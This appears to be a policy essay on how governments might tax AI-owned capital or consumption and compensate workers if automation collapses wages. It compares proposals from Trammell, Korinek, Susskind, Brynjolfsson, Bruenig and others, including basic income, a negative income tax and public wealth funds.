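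Taxes on fixed factors, such as land, radio spectrum and orbital slots for satellites, do not harm growth because they cannot reduce the supply. Neither do taxes on pure monopoly profits. Such taxes may be appealing if scarce land is what drives wages to zero, but natural resources now account for less than 5% of output by Trammell and Korinek's estimate, so taking all of that income would not come close to paying for a 28% transfer. Imas also doubts that a land tax would raise enough. The tax would raise more if land earned a much larger share of output in an automated economy, as it might.

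But consumption taxes raise little from people who hardly spend. Patel observes that most of Mark Zuckerberg's wealth is Meta stock, which Zuckerberg would rather see grow than spend. Korinek and Lockwood consider the extreme case, in which AI systems, or a few owners who already have all the goods they want, reinvest nearly everything. Governments would then have to tax capital directly, and decide how much of it to take each year and how much to leave to grow.

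In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model, the best annual tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. If growth is fast and people have a stronger preference for steady consumption, it is about 11%. In an economy like Korinek and Suh's after the wage collapse, where capital is worth about two years' output, the 4% tax would raise roughly a tenth of output. That is well short of the 28% in the earlier calculation, because Korinek and Lockwood choose the tax that is best for people over the long run, without requiring that workers keep their old income along the way. A government that required this would have to accept slower growth.

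Capital can also move abroad, which Korinek and Lockwood leave out because they model a single economy. If a country taxed data centers heavily, companies might build them elsewhere, since AI services are easy to sell across borders. Trammell and Patel note that American firms are already building data centers in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states. A government can instead tax its residents on capital they own anywhere, but it then has to find their foreign assets and keep the owners from moving. Consumption is harder to relocate, since most people spend money where they live. A country acting alone therefore has another reason to start by taxing consumption, though the tax will still miss owners who spend little or spend abroad.

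### Who would own the capital

Trammell and Patel think that without heavy redistribution, capital would become concentrated in very few hands. In the past, capital accumulation partly corrected itself by making workers more valuable, but that correction disappears if machines can replace workers.

Ownership is already very unequal. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. The American Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for publicly traded stock. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock. The poorer half of the population holds about half of its wealth in housing, and an ordinary house does not help make computers or robots.

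Even if everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same return and paid the same tax rate, Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But rich people tend to save more and earn higher returns, partly because they can invest in private companies closed to small savers. These differences compound, so if one fortune grows by 12% a year and another by 8%, the ratio between them increases about sixfold in 50 years.

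They conclude that a global, highly progressive tax on capital or capital income would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Compensation requires less than that, because workers could receive their old incomes every year even as the gap between them and the richest families widened. Consumption taxes might fund this compensation, but a family that reinvested its income would postpone paying them while its fortune grew.

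Their forecast also depends on small savers remaining shut out of the best investments. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and they expect the trend to continue. In the interview with Patel, Trammell was more hopeful. He noted that most large companies are still public, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to list their shares soon, and guessed that investing in the whole economy would become easier. Easier investing would help people with some savings but would not give capital to people who have none.

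### Sharing income or ownership

A government can share the gains by paying people an income or by giving them capital. As Trammell pointed out, this choice is separate from the choice of tax. A government could tax consumption, buy shares with the money and distribute them to everyone, without having to seize any particular company.

Payments can begin as soon as the money is available. Imas gave the example of a negative income tax, which guarantees a minimum income and reduces the payment as people earn more. Universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in productive assets, takes longer to pay off, so it would do little for someone who lost a job six months later. But its value would rise with the success of AI. For this reason, Korinek and Lockwood recommend public investment funds and broad share ownership before wages collapse. If AI disappoints, the returns will be modest,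 but workers will also need less compensation.

The stake would have to be large. If all income went to capital, workers would need to own 28% of the capital to receive 28% of output. If they spent all of that income, their share of the growing economy would shrink, although at 10% growth the share they needed would shrink too. The government would also have to choose the right assets. A fund that held today's leading AI companies could miss most of the gains if, as Patel suggested, an obscure robotics firm overtook them.

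Compensation is harder for poor countries, which have little capital to share and cannot tax shareholders in California. If machines replace labor, these countries also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import equipment for underused workers to operate. Trammell advises them to start buying stakes in the global economy now, through national funds or subsidies for their citizens' investments. He would also have them keep investing in training, since it could be valuable if full automation takes a long time.

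## Whether compensation would be paid

### Susskind's "Big State"

Daniel Susskind wants the state to replace the labor market as the main way of sharing out income. He argues in *A World Without Work*, and in an interview with Andy Fitch, that machines replace people at some tasks but raise the demand for people at tasks that machines can't yet do. So far the second effect has been stronger, which is why earlier fears of mass unemployment proved wrong. Susskind thinks the first may become stronger during this century.

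Economists used to assume that machines could do only routine tasks, because a programmer had to write down the rules that people followed. Doctors can't fully explain how they reach a diagnosis, so their work seemed safe from automation. Then engineers stopped copying human rules. For example, a Stanford system that recognizes skin cancer about as accurately as leading dermatologists looks for similarities between a patient's freckle and 129,450 earlier cases. A task that people find hard to explain may therefore be easy to automate.

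Susskind predicted that there would be too little work, which is a much weaker claim than that wages would fall to near zero. He doubted that machines with general intelligence would arrive soon. He expected plenty of work over the next couple of decades, but thought many people would lack the skills to do it, so he recommended better education for that period. He expected demand for human work to fall so far that some people earned nothing only later, though others might still earn a great deal.

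His "Big State" would tax those high earners, along with owners of capital and large, profitable companies. It would leave production to markets and concentrate on distribution. It would pay people a basic income and set up a Citizens' Wealth Fund to own valuable capital on their behalf, much as public funds in Norway and Alaska already do.

### What counts as a contribution

Susskind would attach conditions to the basic income. A universal payment gets money to people without jobs, but it doesn't solve what he calls the contribution problem, people's need to feel that everyone gives something back. He quotes the philosopher Jon Elster's objection that "it is unfair for able-bodied people to live off the labor of others." Recipients would therefore have to do unpaid activities that their communities consider valuable. About 15 million people in Britain already volunteer regularly, half as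 many as do paid work, and one estimate values their work at £50 billion a year.

Letting communities decide which contributions qualify creates problems. Caring for a sick parent would probably qualify anywhere, but writing poetry or organizing protests against the local council might not. Someone whose neighbors rejected their contribution could lose their only income, whereas a worker who falls out with an employer can look for another. If machines could tutor children and clean parks as well as people, the required work might also be unnecessary.

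Elster's objection is much weaker under full automation, because recipients would then be living off machines, as shareholders partly do today. It applies best to the halfway stage Susskind expects, when some people work and others can't find jobs. A conditional income doesn't compensate anyone who fails the condition, and those who meet it give up some of their time in return for the money.

Still, Susskind may be right about the politics. Matt Bruenig's *AI could destroy the labor market* (2026) cites a poll by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm, in which 54% of Americans wanted to address unemployment caused by AI by "creating good-paying jobs" and only 17% favored direct income support. The poll doesn't show what people would want if good jobs were no longer possible. CSAIP, a policy group that works with Blue Rose, tested support for 79 policies among 56,000 people. Its *What 56,000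 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) warns that some policies large enough for the problem would struggle to win public support.

### A negative income tax

Google DeepMind's 2026 policy paper, *Economic Policy for AGI*, recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, a payment that depends only on income. Targeted industrial policy plays a supporting role. The paper compares 24 policies using an automated multi-agent evaluation, in conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy without human labor.

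Suppose the government guarantees $20,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone with no income receives $20,000, someone who earns $20,000 receives $10,000, and payments stop once earnings reach $40,000. If wages collapsed, payments would rise automatically. Legislators wouldn't have to agree that a crisis had begun, and officials wouldn't have to work out whose job AI had taken or who had contributed enough to qualify.

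But a guaranteed minimum would not fully compensate high earners. An engineer who used to earn $200,000 would still have lost 90% of that income. Patel, in the interview with Imas and Trammell, doubted that a government could keep sending such a person $200,000 a year while many people with jobs earned much less. Voters would probably oppose this. A program that could win their support would leave many high earners worse off than before, though some people who had earned very little might gain.

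Whether workers are compensated also depends on how quickly jobs are lost. Imas pointed out that a rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points becomes a national emergency if it happens fast, and that governments spent money quickly when COVID struck. If displaced workers instead move gradually into worse-paid jobs over 20 years, there may never be an emergency. A sudden collapse in wages might be the most likely to get a response, though it would be the hardest to pay for.

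Imas also worries that the payments might not last. People who can't earn a living depend on whoever holds power, and a new government could cancel a basic income or a negative income tax. He thinks owning capital is more secure, because owners have property rights. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay with the same title as the DeepMind paper, Jacobs and Imas (2026) therefore judge 11 policies partly by whether they give people agency and democratic power.

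Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away than a basic income or payments from a public wealth fund. Trammell and Ho observe in an essay for the research group Epoch that with a basic income, citizens control capital only through their votes, and that a public fund gives them only a little more control. Alaska's fund pays residents an annual dividend, but in 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. A government could still tax or seize shares that people own directly, but doing so would weaken the same property rights that protect the rich.

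### The Turing Trap

Erik Brynjolfsson thinks that people whose labor has lost its value would be unable to hold on to a share of the gains. His argument in *The Turing Trap* (2022) has four steps:

1. AI that imitates human abilities can replace human labor.
2. Workers who are easy to replace lose their economic bargaining power.
3. Wealth becomes concentrated among those who control the technology, and political power follows it.
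4. Everyone else then depends on the decisions of those people and has no means of improving the outcome.

In "The Turing Trap", Erik Brynjolfsson accepts that a fully automated economy could share its output widely. He doubts the arrangement would last, because the recipients would be in a weak position to stop anyone from changing it.

The second step draws on a theory of contracts in which people who control an indispensable asset can demand both money and a say in decisions. For most workers, that asset is what they know. An employer can't own what a worker knows, and no one person can know everything a business needs, so power is spread among many people. Once a company has captured that knowledge in software, it can own and copy the software and do without the people the knowledge came from.

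The third step is the least secure. Brynjolfsson supports it with the history of free trade. Economists proposed a bargain in which countries would open their markets and use some of the gains to compensate workers who lost out. The winners grew more powerful and, in his account, "reneged on the second part of the bargain".

This is good evidence that possible compensation often goes unpaid, but weaker evidence that people lose political power along with their economic value. Workers hurt by imports were a minority, whereas people who live mainly on their wages would be a large majority if all labor lost its value, and they would still have the vote. Even the workers hurt by imports had some political power, since their anger helped bring about tariffs, though it didn't get them compensation. Brynjolfsson needs to show that wealthy owners could keep defeating or dividing a majority of voters.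 That could happen, but he doesn't show in his essay that it would.

### Incentives to automate

Brynjolfsson thinks the trap is avoidable because AI could extend what people can do instead of replacing them. He calls this augmentation, but he argues that three groups have too much incentive to choose automation.

Technologists like to copy human abilities because they already know that these abilities are possible and useful. A professor who needs a project for a graduate student can pick something that people do and machines don't. Executives find it easier to swap a machine into an existing process than to redesign the business, and labor is most companies' largest expense.

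Policymakers add to the bias through taxes. Brynjolfsson imagines two ventures that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. The government may collect the same corporate tax from both, but only the first also brings in payroll taxes and workers' income taxes. In 2021, the top federal tax rate was 37% on labor income and 20% on long-term capital gains. Investors can also delay paying capital gains tax until they sell, and their heirs never pay it on gains made before they inherited.

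The two rates alone exaggerate the difference. Corporations pay a 21% federal tax on profits, so a shareholder who pays 20% on what remains loses about 37% in all. Capital's advantage comes mainly from the other rules, including payroll taxes on wages and the low effective tax on equipment. Brynjolfsson would remove this advantage and might even tax wages more lightly than capital, for instance by expanding the earned income tax credit, a subsidy for low-paid workers. He also wants the government to support training, because companies hesitate to train people who may leave for a competitor.

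He also expects augmentation to create more wealth than automation. If engineers had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and horse-drawn carts but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, and 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

This is a convincing case against machines that can only repeat what people already do, but it doesn't apply to machines with the full range of human abilities, which could invent the medicine and produce it. People can't keep augmenting such machines if the machines can do the work without them.

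### When automation helps other workers

Other economists doubt that automation and augmentation are distinct. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue in *The Turing Transformation* that a machine that replaces one worker's skill can make another worker more valuable. London taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorizing the city's streets. Navigation apps made that knowledge nearly worthless, and taxi drivers' wages fell, but almost anyone with a car could now do the job. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people were driving for Uber.

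Their model has two tasks, such as navigating and driving, and a firm needs equal amounts of both. Only skilled workers can do the first task well, but anyone can do the second. Suppose one worker in three is skilled and produces one unit of output by spending an hour on each task. The other two can't get jobs in the industry and earn 0.4 each working for themselves.

Now AI takes over the first task, so all three people can spend both hours on the second. That would yield two units each, but splitting the job between a person and a machine wastes, say, 35% of that, and the AI costs a fifth of the rest. That leaves 1.04 units per person. If competition passes all of this on to workers, the two unskilled workers earn more than twice as much as before, and the skilled worker is no worse off.

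In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's model, an employer can bargain down a skilled worker's pay by threatening to adopt AI, even when AI is too expensive to be worth adopting. The economists also leave open whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to keep the gains for themselves.

Brynjolfsson's later research, which they cite, supports part of their case. He, Lindsey Raymond and Danielle Li studied a call center where AI suggested replies to customers' technical questions. The least productive and newest workers improved substantially, while the best gained little or nothing. The tool narrowed the gap between workers even though it imitated what skilled people did. Computers and the internet, which did things people couldn't do, had widened that gap.

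These examples weaken the case for Brynjolfsson's remedy, since a tax on automation could fall on tools that help less skilled workers. He partly anticipates this problem in a note to his essay, where he concedes that the distinction is tricky in practice and prefers broad incentives to rules about specific technologies.

But other workers benefit only if there is a task left for them. A driver who gained from navigation apps loses work to a driverless car. In the model, if a machine could also do the second task, no firm would pay a person more than the machine cost. The reply therefore counters Brynjolfsson's general suspicion of human-like AI, but not his warning about full automation.

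### Whether today's welfare states are a precedent

Bruenig sees no need for new policies. At any given time, most Americans have no job because they are children, retired, ill, caring for others or unemployed. Societies already support such people through unemployment benefits, child allowances, public education and health care. Americans move from employment to joblessness more than 60 million times a year. If AI increases that number, Bruenig argues, governments can tax and spend as social democracies have long done, and higher productivity will make this easier.

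He also doubts that a few AI companies will absorb most of the income that workers lose. One service lets customers switch easily among some 650 language models, many of them free to download, and this competition should limit what any company can charge. It would hold down AI companies' profits but wouldn't raise wages. The savings would go to consumers and to the owners of other assets, and people without wages would still need money to benefit from lower prices.

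In existing welfare states, people can receive an income without any power to withhold their labor. Governments pay pensions to retirees, who can't strike. But retirees have worked and paid taxes, and current workers support them partly because they expect to retire themselves. Working parents vote for schools, and employers and governments benefit from a healthy, educated workforce. Full automation would remove the working majority that pays for the welfare state. It would also remove some of the reasons that the powerful have for keeping it.

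The fall in wages would also create a much larger group of voters who needed support. Nobody has seen whether such a majority could win and keep generous payments from a small class of owners, so we can't tell from today's welfare states whether it would. Bruenig himself describes American policymaking as "deeply impoverished". If the policy tools are as old and reliable as he says, the country's reluctance to use them is a reason to doubt that it would pay full compensation when the bill was much larger.

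### The cost of keeping people necessary

If people cannot rely on payments, governments might try to preserve the value of human work instead, though Trammell and Korinek expect this to be inefficient. Once machines could do everything, keeping people useful would mean giving up better machines.

Korinek and Suh's model suggests how much output an economy would lose by forgoing full automation. In the model, output grows 2% a year under business as usual and eventually 18% a year under full automation. If two economies started with the same output and grew at these rates, the slower one would produce only about 5% as much as the faster one after 20 years, and less than a thousandth as much after 50.

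A milder slowdown might reduce output far less. The model's formulas imply that if machines took over 10% of the remaining tasks each year, output growth would still approach 18% in the long run, and wages would eventually grow by about 16% a year. Wages might fall first, while capital caught up. This path also requires that human tasks never run out, so if machines could do everything, a government would have to reserve some tasks for people forever.

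Some loss of output could be worth it if it gave workers real security. Brynjolfsson's argument gives them a reason to prefer a smaller income that they can bargain for to a larger one that others can cancel. But if machines can do the jobs reserved for people, only the law makes people necessary. If workers went on strike, the government could let machines do their jobs, so their wages would depend on politics almost as much as a basic income would.
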